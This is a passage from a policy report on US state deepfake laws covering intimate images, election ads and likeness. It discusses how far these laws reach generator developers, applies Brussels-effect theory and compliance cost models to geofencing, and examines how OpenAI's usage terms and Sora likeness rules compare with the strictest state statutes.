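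| California AB 621: anyone else | Any person or company, including a general toolmaker | Knowing facilitation or reckless aiding |
| Arkansas HB 1529 | The provider or developer of the generator that made the image | Lack of reasonable safeguards |

### How few of these laws reach a generator's maker

Ding and colleagues (2026) took the 63 enacted laws that covered everyone from Public Citizen's list of intimate-image laws, as it stood on 7 May 2026, and compared each one with a chart of 11 kinds of technology behind AI-made intimate images. The chart includes training datasets, models and the apps built on them, as well as search engines, app stores, hosting companies and payment processors. Five of the laws explicitly mention technology companies, and they address only three of the 11 kinds: distribution platforms, models and the interfaces through which people use models.

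Three of the 63 laws mention the makers of generators. Texas's SB 441 exempts them, and Tennessee's HB 769 covers only tools for making images of minors. Arkansas's HB 1529 is the only one that clearly lets the state sue the maker of a generator over an image of an adult.

The mapping's selection method also left out some relevant laws. Public Citizen labels AB 621 "Platform requirements" instead of "Everyone", so the filter probably removed it. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act does not appear on Public Citizen's list of intimate-image bills. Minnesota passed its ban on the day the researchers copied Public Citizen's data, and they discuss it separately. With these laws included, at least five states have an intimate-image law that could apply to toolmakers: Arkansas, California, Minnesota, Tennessee and Texas. A company with a general-purpose generator faces little risk under the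 Tennessee and Texas laws. Its main legal risk is in Arkansas and Minnesota, and in California if a court finds it reckless.

Arkansas's law may be harder to enforce than it looks, because the attorney general must show that a particular company's technology was used to create the image. Mai and colleagues point out that people who share such images rarely reveal how they made them, and that researchers disagree about whether watermarks survive when someone retrains a model. The law would be easiest to enforce against a company whose chatbot posts its pictures publicly under its own name.

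A company that wants to prove its safeguards are reasonable also has trouble testing those against sexual images of children, because the usual test is to try to defeat the safeguard, and success would produce illegal material. England and Wales have created a legal defence for authorised testers, but it isn't yet in operation. Mai and colleagues find no equivalent in the United States. The Texas Act protects a developer that discovers a violation through its own adversarial testing, but only from liability under that Act.

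### Election deepfakes

Election deepfake laws regulate the timing and presentation of a fake far more than its creation. Laws that apply only for a set number of days around an election usually use a 90-day window, according to MultiState. Texas uses 30 days, Montana uses 60 for certain elections, and Colorado uses 60 before a primary and 90 before a general election. California's AB 2839, which was blocked, applied from 120 days before an election to, in some cases, 60 days after it.

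A short pre-election window limits the burden on political speech and focuses on the weeks when a lie is hardest to correct. But it works poorly for online video, because a clip posted in August can still be circulating in November.

Most states allow labeled political deepfakes. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a June 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, gives New Mexico and Mississippi as examples. MultiState and Ballotpedia each count four states that ban deceptive deepfakes even with a label, but they probably mean different states. MultiState names Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas. Ballotpedia counted three in July 2025, including California, so its four are more likely California, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas.

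States require different labels. According to WashU Law's *Political Media*, California's AB 2355 requires political committees to use the sentence "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence". Some other states specify the type size, and some give only general guidance. Some require a label on any ad that uses AI, while others require one only if the ad would deceive a reasonable person. A campaign advertising in several states could satisfy most of the labelling rules by using the longest and largest label everywhere, but it would still have to drop the ad in states that ban it.

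Colorado also requires the file's metadata to contain the disclosure statement, the identity of the tool that made the deepfake, and the date and time of its creation. Washington requires metadata labels as well, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

Many state deepfake laws protect satire by covering only material realistic enough to convince a reasonable person that the events happened, and many also exempt satire explicitly. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake election advertising laws vary state by state* mentions two examples from the 2026 campaign. Spencer Pratt's AI videos of himself saving Los Angeles as Batman are an easy case because nobody would mistake them for news footage. Deepfakes that put Representative Thomas Massie in an invented "throuple" with two Democratic congresswomen are a harder case. Viewers might well see the joke, but the format is realistic,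 so whether they need a label could depend on whether a court thinks a reasonable voter would believe them. Courts overturned the California and Hawaii laws partly over satire.

Liability usually falls on whoever paid for or sponsored the ad, and in most states the candidate shown can sue to have it taken down. California allows anyone to sue, while in Maryland only the state can enforce the law. Some laws require proof that the distributor meant to deceive, and others require only that the distributor should have known the content was fake. News organisations and online platforms are typically exempt. Penalties range from small fines to prison. The Montana Legislature's *Statutes Governing the Use of AI in Elections and Campaigns* (2024) lists up to 90 days in jail for a first offence in Minnesota and up to five years for a second offence within five years.

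None of the election laws these sources describe places a duty on the company that makes the generator. When legislators have tried to regulate anyone other than the person who spreads the deepfake, they have targeted platforms, as California did with the law that Section 230 preempted. Vermont considered a bill with platform requirements in 2026, but Public Citizen lists it as having failed in May.

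Colorado's metadata rule comes closest to involving toolmakers because the file has to name the tool, but the duty falls on the person distributing the video. A generator that writes its own name and the time into each file would make compliance easier, since the campaign would otherwise have to add them by hand. California's AI Transparency Act requires embedded disclosures, but as a general rule that is not specific to elections. Shapanka, in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, counts AI developers among those who must deal with "outdated rules written for other problems", so a developer may face other kinds of claim over an election video.

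### One video in four states

Suppose a campaign consultant uses a general-purpose video generator to make a realistic clip of the rival candidate telling donors she will close the county hospital, which she never said. He posts the clip without a label 75 days before a general election, hoping voters will believe it.

| State | Does the election law apply on day 75? | What the poster must do | What the developer must do |
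|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | No, because the window is 30 days | Nothing yet, but he must not distribute it in the last 30 days, even with a label | Nothing |
| Michigan | Yes, because the window is 90 days | Add a disclosure or take the clip down | Nothing |
| Colorado | Yes, because the window before a general election is 90 days | Add a visible disclosure and the required metadata, or take the clip down | Nothing |
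| Maryland | Yes, unless the law has a window that the summaries omit | Take the clip down; a label does not help | Nothing |

These results are based on published summaries of the four laws. Public Citizen's October 2026 list includes no later election deepfake law in Texas, Michigan or Colorado, and Maryland's law dates only from May.

Starting on the thirtieth day before the vote, the Texas ban would apply to the consultant if he reposted the clip or paid to promote it. It is less clear whether leaving the old post online counts as distributing it.

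Michigan's law prohibits publishing deceptive media with the aim of harming a candidate and misleading voters, which describes the consultant well. It might not cover a supporter who shared the clip believing it was genuine. MultiState's *How AI Deepfakes in Elections Are Prompting New State Laws* explains that Michigan modelled its disclosure requirement on existing rules that make campaigns say who paid for an ad.

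Colorado requires a label on an election deepfake posted 75 days before a general election, but not on one posted 75 days before a primary, where the requirement starts 60 days out. For a general election, an on-screen "made with AI" label is not enough, because the file must also identify the generator.

In Maryland, the candidate cannot sue under the election law, so she would have to persuade the state to act. Wiley Rein describes the Maryland and Texas bans as covering realistic impersonation intended to deceive voters, so the consultant's intent matters there as well. He could defend himself by showing that the clip was obvious parody, but a disclaimer probably wouldn't protect him.

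The developer has no election-law duty in any of the four states, whether or not the video is labelled. It does not have to refuse the prompt, detect the candidate's face or add a visible label. It would face more legal risk if its own chatbot published the clip in a public thread, as Grok did with its pictures on X. The developer would then arguably be a distributor as well as a toolmaker, and in a state that penalises distributors who should have known the content was fake, it would need to rely on the exemption for platforms.

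## What economic theory predicts developers will do

Only a handful of state deepfake laws impose duties on the companies that make AI generators, and Minnesota's nudification ban is the most demanding. A company with users in every state must decide whether to obey that ban only in Minnesota, everywhere, or not at all. Scholars of trade and regulation have studied this kind of decision since the 1990s, mostly in the car, chemical and food industries.

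### The California and Brussels effects

According to *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, an essay on globalisation and national rules, virtually all scholars who have examined the "race to the bottom" dispute it. This is the weakening of regulation that many people expect from economic competition, because companies can move to wherever the rules are loosest. In *Trading up*, the political scientist David Vogel (1995) described an opposite pattern, which he called the California effect. He argued that California had led the country on car emissions standards since the early 1970s. A carmaker that wanted Californian customers had to build cleaner cars, and building one clean model for everyone could be cheaper than running two production lines.

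Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, applied the idea to the European Union and named the result the Brussels effect. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) gives five conditions for one jurisdiction's rule to spread through the market. The jurisdiction must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and a preference for strict ones. It must regulate targets that cannot easily move away, which she calls inelastic. The company's product or conduct must be non-divisible, meaning that keeping different standards in different places is illegal, technically impossible or too expensive.

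Bradford also distinguishes two ways a strict rule can spread. In a de facto effect, companies apply the rule in places that never adopted it, as a developer would if it followed Minnesota's ban in Ohio. In a de jure effect, other governments copy the rule into their own law.

### The five conditions applied to generators

Minnesota has under 2 per cent of the country's population, so its market gives it little leverage over developers. Bradford notes that a European rule on recyclable parts and toxic metals had almost no influence on American carmakers, because they sold virtually no cars in Europe. An AI developer can likewise withdraw a feature, or the whole product, from a small state while losing little revenue. Leaving California is much harder, because about one in nine Americans lives there.

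Enforcement capacity depends partly on the penalty, which Fortune (2026) reports is $500,000 per violation in Minnesota, and partly on whether the state can detect a violation. Minnesota's officials could simply try a public generator, whereas Arkansas has to prove which company's technology made a particular image.

Minnesota clearly prefers a strict rule. Its legislators voted 197 to 1 for the ban, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). xAI complains that the ban has no safe harbour for companies that try in good faith to prevent such images, and that it applies even when the person shown consented. On voice and likeness, by contrast, different states are strictest on different points. In that situation, Bradford expects a company that cannot separate its markets to follow a combination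 of rules stricter than any one regulator requires.

The target is also fairly inelastic. These laws generally apply based on where the user is, so a developer can't avoid them by moving its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) makes the same point about California's AI laws and concludes that they create a California effect. But that doesn't follow on Bradford's account, where the first four conditions only make a company obey inside the strict jurisdiction, and the fifth determines whether the company applies the rule elsewhere.

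Small undressing apps are a partial exception, since an anonymous owner abroad can close one and reopen it under another name. This is a reason for California's AB 621 to cover hosting companies and payment processors, which are much less likely to disappear.

Generative AI differs most from Bradford's examples in non-divisibility. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the deal collapsed worldwide, because two companies cannot merge in one market and stay separate in another. Dow Chemical chose to make all its production comply with EU chemical rules. But film distributors sold DVDs with region codes, which let them vary release dates, content and price by region.

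Some parts of a generator are easier to vary by state than others. Siegmann and Anderljung argue in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that separate versions cost more when a developer must change something fundamental early in development, which they call "early forking". Training separate models is the extreme case. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation puts the cost of training two frontier models, one for the San Francisco Bay Area and one for everyone else, at around a billion dollars. If a state regulated what goes into a model's training, developers would therefore tend to follow that rule nationwide.

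Filters, account settings and single features come much later in the process, and a company can switch them by location. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites xAI's sworn declaration as evidence that the company can selectively deactivate Grok's image-editing feature. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had already changed in Minnesota before the judge ruled. None of the deepfake statutes described so far dictates how to train a model. The theory therefore predicts that developers will often apply nudity restrictions only in the states that require them.

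Siegmann and Anderljung see a modest chance that companies will display AI labels even where no law requires them. Limiting labels to the places that require them would be easy, but removing a label could look dishonest. Siegmann and Anderljung also suggest that developers whose models other companies build on may want those products to meet strict rules by default. These developers often cannot tell where the final user is, so a filter inside the model is simpler than a separate rule for each state.

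### Doubts about the California effect

The evidence for the effect outside the car industry is mixed. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, used state data on pollution control costs from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". Their measure covered pollution control in general, so the result is compatible with Vogel's account of cars, but it is a reason for caution about generalising from cars to other industries. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* found evidence consistent with the effect in developing countries' exports of cars and parts to countries with stricter emissions standards.

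Both studies test whether strict rules spread from one government to another. Neither shows what a company does with its own product in a state without a rule, so they are weak evidence either way about what AI developers will do.

Other critics believe the effect is real and object to it. Adam Thierer, in testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, argued that the idea of states as laboratories fails when one or two large states impose their standard on the whole nation. His objection applies most strongly to rules on training, which a company cannot satisfy separately for each state, and much less to rules it can satisfy by turning off one feature for users in one state.

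### What each response costs

A cost-minded company would compare three sums:

- The strictest-standard approach costs the feature's value everywhere.
- Geofencing costs the feature's value in the strict states, plus the price of building a separate version, plus upkeep for each strict state.
- Non-compliance costs the chance of enforcement times the penalty, added up over the strict states.

The figures in this example are invented. An image-editing feature earns $3.06 million a year, of which $60,000 comes from one strict state. A second version costs $400,000 to build and $20,000 a year per state to maintain. If the company changes nothing, there are 20 violations a year in each strict state, each costing $500,000. In the second row, 30 strict states account for 80 per cent of the feature's value.

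| Situation | Strictest standard | Geofencing | Ignoring the law, 10% chance of enforcement | Ignoring the law, 2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strict state | $3.06m | $0.48m | $1m | $0.2m |
| Thirty strict states | $3.06m | About $3.45m | $30m | $6m |

When only one state is strict, a uniform national rule is the company's worst choice at either chance of enforcement, because it would give up $3 million in other states to save a fraction of that. Geofencing is cheaper than ignoring the law only if the chance of enforcement is above 4.8 per cent. A severe penalty that is rarely imposed can therefore have less effect than a moderate one imposed often.

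If thirty states have strict laws, geofencing costs $400,000 to build and $600,000 to maintain. That $1 million protects only the $612,000 that the feature earns in the remaining states. The developer loses the $2.448 million from the strict states either way, so a uniform rule is cheaper.

The result also depends on the company's size. If the feature earned ten times as much, the lenient states would be worth $6.12 million, and geofencing would easily pay for itself. Large developers should therefore keep separate versions for longer than small ones. A company that built its second version when the first state acted has already spent the $400,000, so with thirty strict states it would compare about $3.05 million a year with $3.06 million. It might well keep geofencing when a new competitor would choose one national rule.

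The chance of enforcement matters much less under a law with a cure period, such as the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, because a developer's cheapest option for a curable violation is to wait for the notice and then fix it.

Companies sometimes fail to comply with state laws. California's privacy law requires many websites to offer a link for opting out of the sale of personal data. *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (2024) found that almost 30 per cent of the sites very likely subject to the law had no such link nearly eight months after the requirement took effect. This figure overstates non-compliance, because 43 of 148 for-profit sites without the link stated that they did not sell personal data, and 37 had another opt-out method in their privacy policies. But the researchers found no mention of the law or opt-out rights on 41 of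 the sites, and no privacy policy on five.

### What the sums leave out

The example assumes that public opinion of a feature doesn't affect its value. But a tool that makes fake nude images of strangers can drive away advertisers and payment processors even in states with no relevant law. If Apple removed the company's app from its store, the loss could easily exceed $3.06 million, and the company would then drop the feature nationwide even if no state had banned it.

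Private lawsuits add to the cost of keeping the feature anywhere. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, also covers xAI's products in its stock-market filing. According to Minnesota's memorandum, SpaceX has set aside over half a billion dollars for potential litigation losses, including claims over Grok. An expense of that size would outweigh everything in the table.

If a court may soon strike down a state's ban, a company has reason to delay building a separate version for that state, or to switch the feature off there crudely while it waits. But when the penalty is $500,000 per violation, a company unsure whether a swimsuit edit counts as nudification has reason to block more than the law requires.

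Some users also hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN). Suppose two of the 20 violations in each strict state get past the geofence this way, and the state holds the company responsible for them. With a 10 per cent chance of enforcement, this adds an expected $100,000 to the cost of geofencing one state and $3 million to the cost of geofencing thirty, almost doubling the latter. A uniform rule avoids this problem because it applies wherever the user is, although its filters will still sometimes fail.

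A developer cannot geofence an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. It cannot recall the copies, does not know where people run them and cannot stop users from removing a filter. It has to choose one version for everyone before release. If Ding and colleagues are right that Minnesota's ban does not cover models, the ban gives the developer little legal reason to choose the stricter version.

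### How far one state's rule may reach

Whether a product can differ from state to state affects a developer's costs, and it can also affect whether courts uphold a state law. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from it a limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, on state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden that commerce. In 1997 a federal court relied on this limit to strike down a New York law against online material harmful to minors, reasoning that a website could not block only New Yorkers.

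In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs raised in very small stalls, even though it affected farms in other states. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) explains that the Court rejected any automatic rule against non-discriminatory laws with out-of-state effects. Judges can still strike down a law whose burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, but four justices thought the producers had alleged no such burden. Producers could give all their pigs more space, separate the pork bound for California, or leave that market. An AI developer has much the same lawful options in Minnesota.

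Goldsmith and Volokh argue in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* that the Ross decision gives states more room to regulate the internet. They note that online companies already locate their users for advertising and fraud detection, and conclude that a company's wish to run one national product earns no special protection. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* extends the argument to AI companies, which already adapt their products to different jurisdictions. But Goldsmith and Volokh add the condition that the state law should excuse a company that makes reasonable efforts to keep forbidden content out of the state. If xAI is right that Minnesota's ban has no safe harbour, their argument only partly supports the ban.

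The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) argues that a state oversteps when its law forces AI labs to change how they train models used nationwide. This objection applies much more strongly to training rules, which a company cannot follow for one state alone, than to bans it can satisfy with a location check. So the rules most likely to spread across the country are also the most open to this constitutional challenge.

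The *Ross* decision left some limits on a state's power to regulate conduct elsewhere. American Innovators Network (2025), an industry group, points out that the federal appeals court covering Minnesota later struck down the state's controls on drug manufacturers' prices because they governed sales made outside Minnesota. If Minnesota fined a California company over a picture that a man in Wisconsin made of his Wisconsin neighbour, the company could raise a similar objection. The objection would be much weaker if the man had made the picture in Minneapolis. Its strength is less clear if he made the picture in Wisconsin but the woman in it lived in Duluth, Minnesota.

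## What developers' published rules say

A company that applied the strictest state's rule to all its users would normally write that rule into its terms, because it can suspend people who break them. Terms are also easy to change, so they should reflect a new state law early. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a good company to check because it has offered image, video and voice generation under the same set of state laws, dates its main documents, and changed its likeness rules for video more than once in six months. Its choices are only weak evidence about Google, Midjourney or a Chinese video company, which have different customers and face different legal risks.

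### What OpenAI's users agree to

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, cover all of its products. They prohibit using someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or a voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Using a likeness without consent breaks this rule only if it could cause such confusion, so an obvious cartoon of someone's boss is allowed without the boss's consent, and a realistic clip with a large "made with AI" caption might be too. The policies also ban non-consensual intimate content, the sexualisation of anyone under 18, impersonation and political campaigning.

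OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) are stricter than its usage policies, which took effect a week after the terms were updated. Users may not reproduce a person's likeness from an uploaded picture or video without "express consent and all necessary rights", even if the result would not fool anyone. The same condition applies to Prompt-to-Voice, a tool that lets companies building on OpenAI's models create a synthetic voice from a written description. The service terms override the rest of a customer's agreement in a conflict, so the stricter condition probably prevails where both apply. But the clause on pictures covers only models that accept images or video as input. If a user types a senator's name and uploads nothing, only the looser rule in the usage policies seems to apply.

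Neither document names a state or sets different rules for users in different states. OpenAI's list of changes to the usage policies calls the October 2025 version a "universal set of policies", and none of its 14 entries since 2021 mentions likeness or deepfakes. A printout of OpenAI's *Usage policies* from 3 October 2025 contains the likeness clause. OpenAI revised the document again in October 2026, less than three months after Minnesota's nudification ban took effect. The changes it described covered model training, children, high-stakes decisions and national security, but not intimate images of adults.

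OpenAI leaves compliance with state law to the user, warning that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements". An advertiser therefore has to find out independently whether Illinois requires written consent, or whether a dead singer's heirs have registered their rights in California.

In its service terms, OpenAI also promises to cover business customers if they are sued for intellectual property infringement over the model's output. Whether that includes right of publicity claims is arguable, and the promise does not apply if the customer had no right to use the uploaded material or ignored OpenAI's safety features. OpenAI also excludes Prompt-to-Voice from the promise. This may be because the tool is new, since OpenAI gives no indemnity for test versions either. But the exclusion leaves customers with the risk that a synthetic voice happens to sound like a real person, which is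 the kind of output for which Tennessee's law is most demanding.

### The same rules beside the strictest state laws

OpenAI's terms match or exceed the strictest state statute on some points but not on others.

| Point | OpenAI's written rule | Strictest state rule | Which is tighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a living person's voice | Express consent for a voice made with Prompt-to-Voice; otherwise consent if the result could pass as authentic | Tennessee protects any readily identifiable voice, even in an unrealistic imitation | The state, except for Prompt-to-Voice |
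| Form of consent for advertising | Express | Illinois requires it in writing | The state |
| Imitating the dead | No separate rule; the user needs "all necessary rights" for uploads and created voices | California requires the rights holders' consent, and ignorance is no defence | The state |
| Nude images of adults | No non-consensual intimate content | Minnesota bans nudification tools, by xAI's account even where the person consented | The state |
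| Election deepfakes | No political campaigning | Maryland bans deceptive deepfakes even with a label | OpenAI |
| Synthetic speech in advertisements | Customers must always disclose that speech from Prompt-to-Voice is AI-generated | California's SB 1050 requires disclosure if the synthetic performer appears prominently | OpenAI |

A consultant in Texas who posts a fake clip of a rival candidate, made with OpenAI's tools, 75 days before an election would break OpenAI's rules but not the state's ban, which applies only in the last 30 days. State election laws probably don't explain why OpenAI is stricter, since none of them places a duty on toolmakers. OpenAI also bans the use of its tools for lobbying and for campaigning in general, which suggests that the company wanted to stay out of politics altogether.

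OpenAI's disclosure clause for synthetic speech resembles California's SB 1050 but may not be a response to it. California passed SB 1050 in September 2026, and OpenAI updated its service terms on 13 November. That is only the date of the latest change to the document, so the clause might be older than the statute. The clause also covers audiobooks and telephone menus, which SB 1050 does not cover.

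OpenAI's safeguards on nude images appear to go further than its terms. The written ban depends on consent, which an image generator cannot verify. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety report on the image model it released in September 2026, describes checks that do not depend on consent. One model reviews the request before generation starts, and a second reviews any uploaded picture, the prompt and the finished image. OpenAI treats sexual deepfakes of real people as violations throughout. When OpenAI tested the more protected of two versions with prompts written to produce forbidden sexual images of any kind, about 0.5 per cent of the prompts got such an image past the safeguards. That failure rate might well satisfy Arkansas's law but not Minnesota's.

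### How OpenAI checks consent

Requiring "express consent" in the terms does not establish that anyone gave it. OpenAI's most elaborate system for obtaining consent was in Sora, its video app, which let users record their own appearance and voice as a reusable "cameo", later renamed a "character". According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), only the users themselves could decide who else might put them in a video, and they could withdraw permission at any time. They could see and delete any video that included them, even other people's unpublished drafts. They could also set stricter limits, such as barring embarrassing situations or major changes to their appearance. Few of the state laws give anyone this much continuing control. Most concern whether consent existed when someone made or published the imitation.

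In March 2026 OpenAI added a much weaker method of confirming consent. Users could upload photographs of family and friends and turn them into videos after attesting that the people shown had agreed. A man could use a photograph of a woman he knows without her consent by falsely attesting that she had agreed. OpenAI tried to compensate by applying tighter content filters to these videos than to characters, adding further limits for anyone who looked young, and watermarking every shared video.

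An attestation may still help the company legally, in the same way as a cloning service's tick-box, because most likeness statutes require knowledge.

Sora's API, which let other software use the model, rejected requests for real people, including public figures, and any input image with a human face, according to OpenAI's *Video generation with Sora*. It also blocked reusable characters with a human likeness by default, although customers could ask OpenAI's sales staff about an exception. The likeness rules for the same model therefore differed between the app and the API, and between ordinary and approved API customers, but none of OpenAI's documents describes rules that differ by state.

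A cloning service can check each speaker by having them read out a new sentence, but Prompt-to-Voice generates a voice from a written description, so there is no speaker to check. A customer who asks for a gravelly, unhurried baritone may unintentionally get a voice that listeners recognise as a particular actor's. The only check for this in the service terms is the customer's promise not to reproduce anyone's voice without consent, and the customer may not know whose voice has been reproduced.

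### From opt-out to opt-in

OpenAI has also used opposite defaults for still images and video. Under the July 2025 version of its *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), users could not edit a picture of a real person without explicit consent, but ChatGPT could often generate a public figure from a text prompt. Public figures who objected had to fill in a form. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay by an OpenAI policy lead, explains that the company created an opt-out list because it did not want to decide who was "important enough" for special protection.

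OpenAI released Sora 2, a video model that also generated sound, with the Sora app on 30 September 2025 under an opt-in rule. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the app at launch would not generate public figures from text, restricted uploads showing realistic people, and blocked depictions of real people in general unless they had consented through a cameo. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) gave users the same assurance.

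OpenAI says in its system card that it was careful with video because realistic video with sound made misuse of a person's likeness more worrying. The difference between the two defaults could instead reflect state law, since Illinois's rule on digital replicas probably leaves out still pictures. But that explanation is more complicated, and OpenAI's treatment of dead people makes it less convincing.

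### The dead, the living and the estates

Michigan Public (2025) reported that soon after the launch, Sora users were making videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X. California's AB 1836, the strict-liability law on replicas of the dead, had then been in force for nine months. OpenAI's safeguards were loosest for depictions of the dead, which a company prioritizing the strictest state laws would have addressed first. The law's exceptions may have covered many of the clips, but OpenAI did not publicly rely on them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) quotes a company statement that referred to "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures".

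OpenAI changed its position in the same statement. By 17 October it had paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after complaints from his estate, and it now held that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. The families of Robin Williams and George Carlin had also complained. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) describes the resulting rule, which let estates and other representatives ask OpenAI not to allow a dead person's likeness. This was an opt-out, like the one for ChatGPT's pictures, whereas AB 1836 requires consent before anyone makes the replica. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a commentary on the University of Miami Law Review's website, criticised OpenAI for still allowing dead celebrities after it had strengthened its safeguards for living ones.

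OpenAI's written rule on living people was already strict, but Sora did not enforce it. During the invitation-only launch, users generated the actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice without his consent. He went to SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, and the big talent agencies also objected publicly. In a statement quoted by MPR News (2025), United Talent Agency attacked Sora and any other platform seeking to profit from its clients' "intellectual property and likeness". On 20 October OpenAI, Cranston, the union and the agencies issued a joint statement, which Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reprints in full. OpenAI expressed regret, said it had strengthened its safeguards and promised to respond quickly to complaints. The opt-in policy did not change, and OpenAI's published rules were almost the same before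 and after the affair.

OpenAI also faced a copyright dispute over Sora at the same time. Users had made many videos of SpongeBob SquarePants, Pikachu and Mario, and eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised copyright holders controls similar to the opt-in model that Sora already used for likenesses. Film studios and game companies may therefore have benefited from the likeness rule, but their complaints do not explain why OpenAI adopted it.

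### Why the rules changed

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) attributes the restrictions on public figures to an outcry from estates and the actors' union. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that OpenAI agreed to work with the union and agencies after alarm spread through Hollywood. The only legislation mentioned in the joint statement is the federal NO FAKES bill, which OpenAI and its critics both endorsed. The statement does not cite the replica laws then in force in Tennessee, Illinois and California.

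State law could still have influenced OpenAI even if it did not appear in a press release. An estate's complaint is more worrying to a company if the estate can sue, as it can in California, and a company that has received a complaint can hardly claim ignorance under the Tennessee and Illinois statutes. OpenAI's promise to deal with complaints promptly is close to what a lawyer would recommend under those statutes, but also to what a company would offer to end a month of bad publicity, and the public record does not show whether either reason led to it. The record is better evidence that OpenAI did not design Sora around the strictest state laws from the beginning, because it allowed depictions of dead celebrities by default and began to make concessions only when families objected.

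Most people also cannot apply the kind of pressure that worked on OpenAI. Cranston was famous, had a union and an agency, and got a joint statement within three weeks of the launch. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, studied harm from synthetic voices using 569 recorded incidents, 1,067 reports from people in the United States and 2,221 Reddit discussions. They argue that well-known celebrities may get legal help and cooperation from platforms, while ordinary people, voice actors and minor internet personalities face disproportionate risks. A company that changes its rules in response to public complaints will tend to protect people who can attract attention.

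### Where the Sora rules stand now

OpenAI published the rule allowing photographs of friends and family on 23 March 2026. The next day, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company was closing Sora to save computing power and narrow its focus. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website closed on 26 April and the API on 24 September. OpenAI has not offered a direct replacement for the API. Neither account attributes the closure to state law, and OpenAI would probably not have loosened its likeness rules the day before if it were withdrawing Sora over legal risk.

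OpenAI's service terms of November 2026 still explain what rights users give up when they share a video to the Sora feed or upload a cameo, although the app closed more than six months earlier and its consent system is no longer available. A researcher who relied on the terms alone would wrongly conclude that OpenAI still ran an opt-in likeness service.

Sora may return under another company's rules. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported the plan in October 2026, and a Chinese summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, adds that OpenAI was negotiating with a film-technology start-up whose founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research head, Bill Peebles. The two companies had not agreed on terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would receive the model itself. If the start-up sells to film producers, most of the people depicted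 will probably be performers under contract, and California's rule on replica clauses would matter more than any control in an app.

### Labels as a comparison

Labelling AI-made content differs from protecting likeness because a company can label a picture without knowing who is in it or whether that person agreed. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 American and European bills and laws on labelling from January 2022 to the start of January 2025, seven of which had passed. They expect companies to do little without outside pressure, since a label may put customers off. Their example is OpenAI, which reportedly decided in 2024 not to watermark ChatGPT's text, partly because it feared people would use the product less.

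OpenAI has treated pictures and video differently from text. Every Sora video carried C2PA metadata, a signed record of a file's origin in a common industry format, and videos that users downloaded from the app or website also had a visible moving watermark. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, the company kept the metadata and added SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. It applies SynthID to pictures made through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and the API, with no exception for any state. This fits Siegmann and Anderljung's suggestion that companies might label content even where no law requires it. Commercial interest probably explains the exception for text, since someone who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT may care much more about an invisible mark than someone who makes a poster with it.

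A 2026 amendment extended California's AI Transparency Act to small generators. It changes little for OpenAI, which has far more than a million monthly users and was already embedding metadata in 2025.

A campaign in Colorado would need to put a visible disclosure on a deepfake, though C2PA metadata might supply part of what the state requires in the file. The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 lists no visible label, so the campaign would have to add its own. Making the picture with ChatGPT would itself break OpenAI's ban on political campaigning.

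## Features changed or withheld in particular states

xAI has told a federal court that Grok works differently in Minnesota. This is the best-documented case of a developer geofencing an image generator because of a state deepfake law. OpenAI's published rules on likeness are the same in every state.

### How a geofence works, and how it fails

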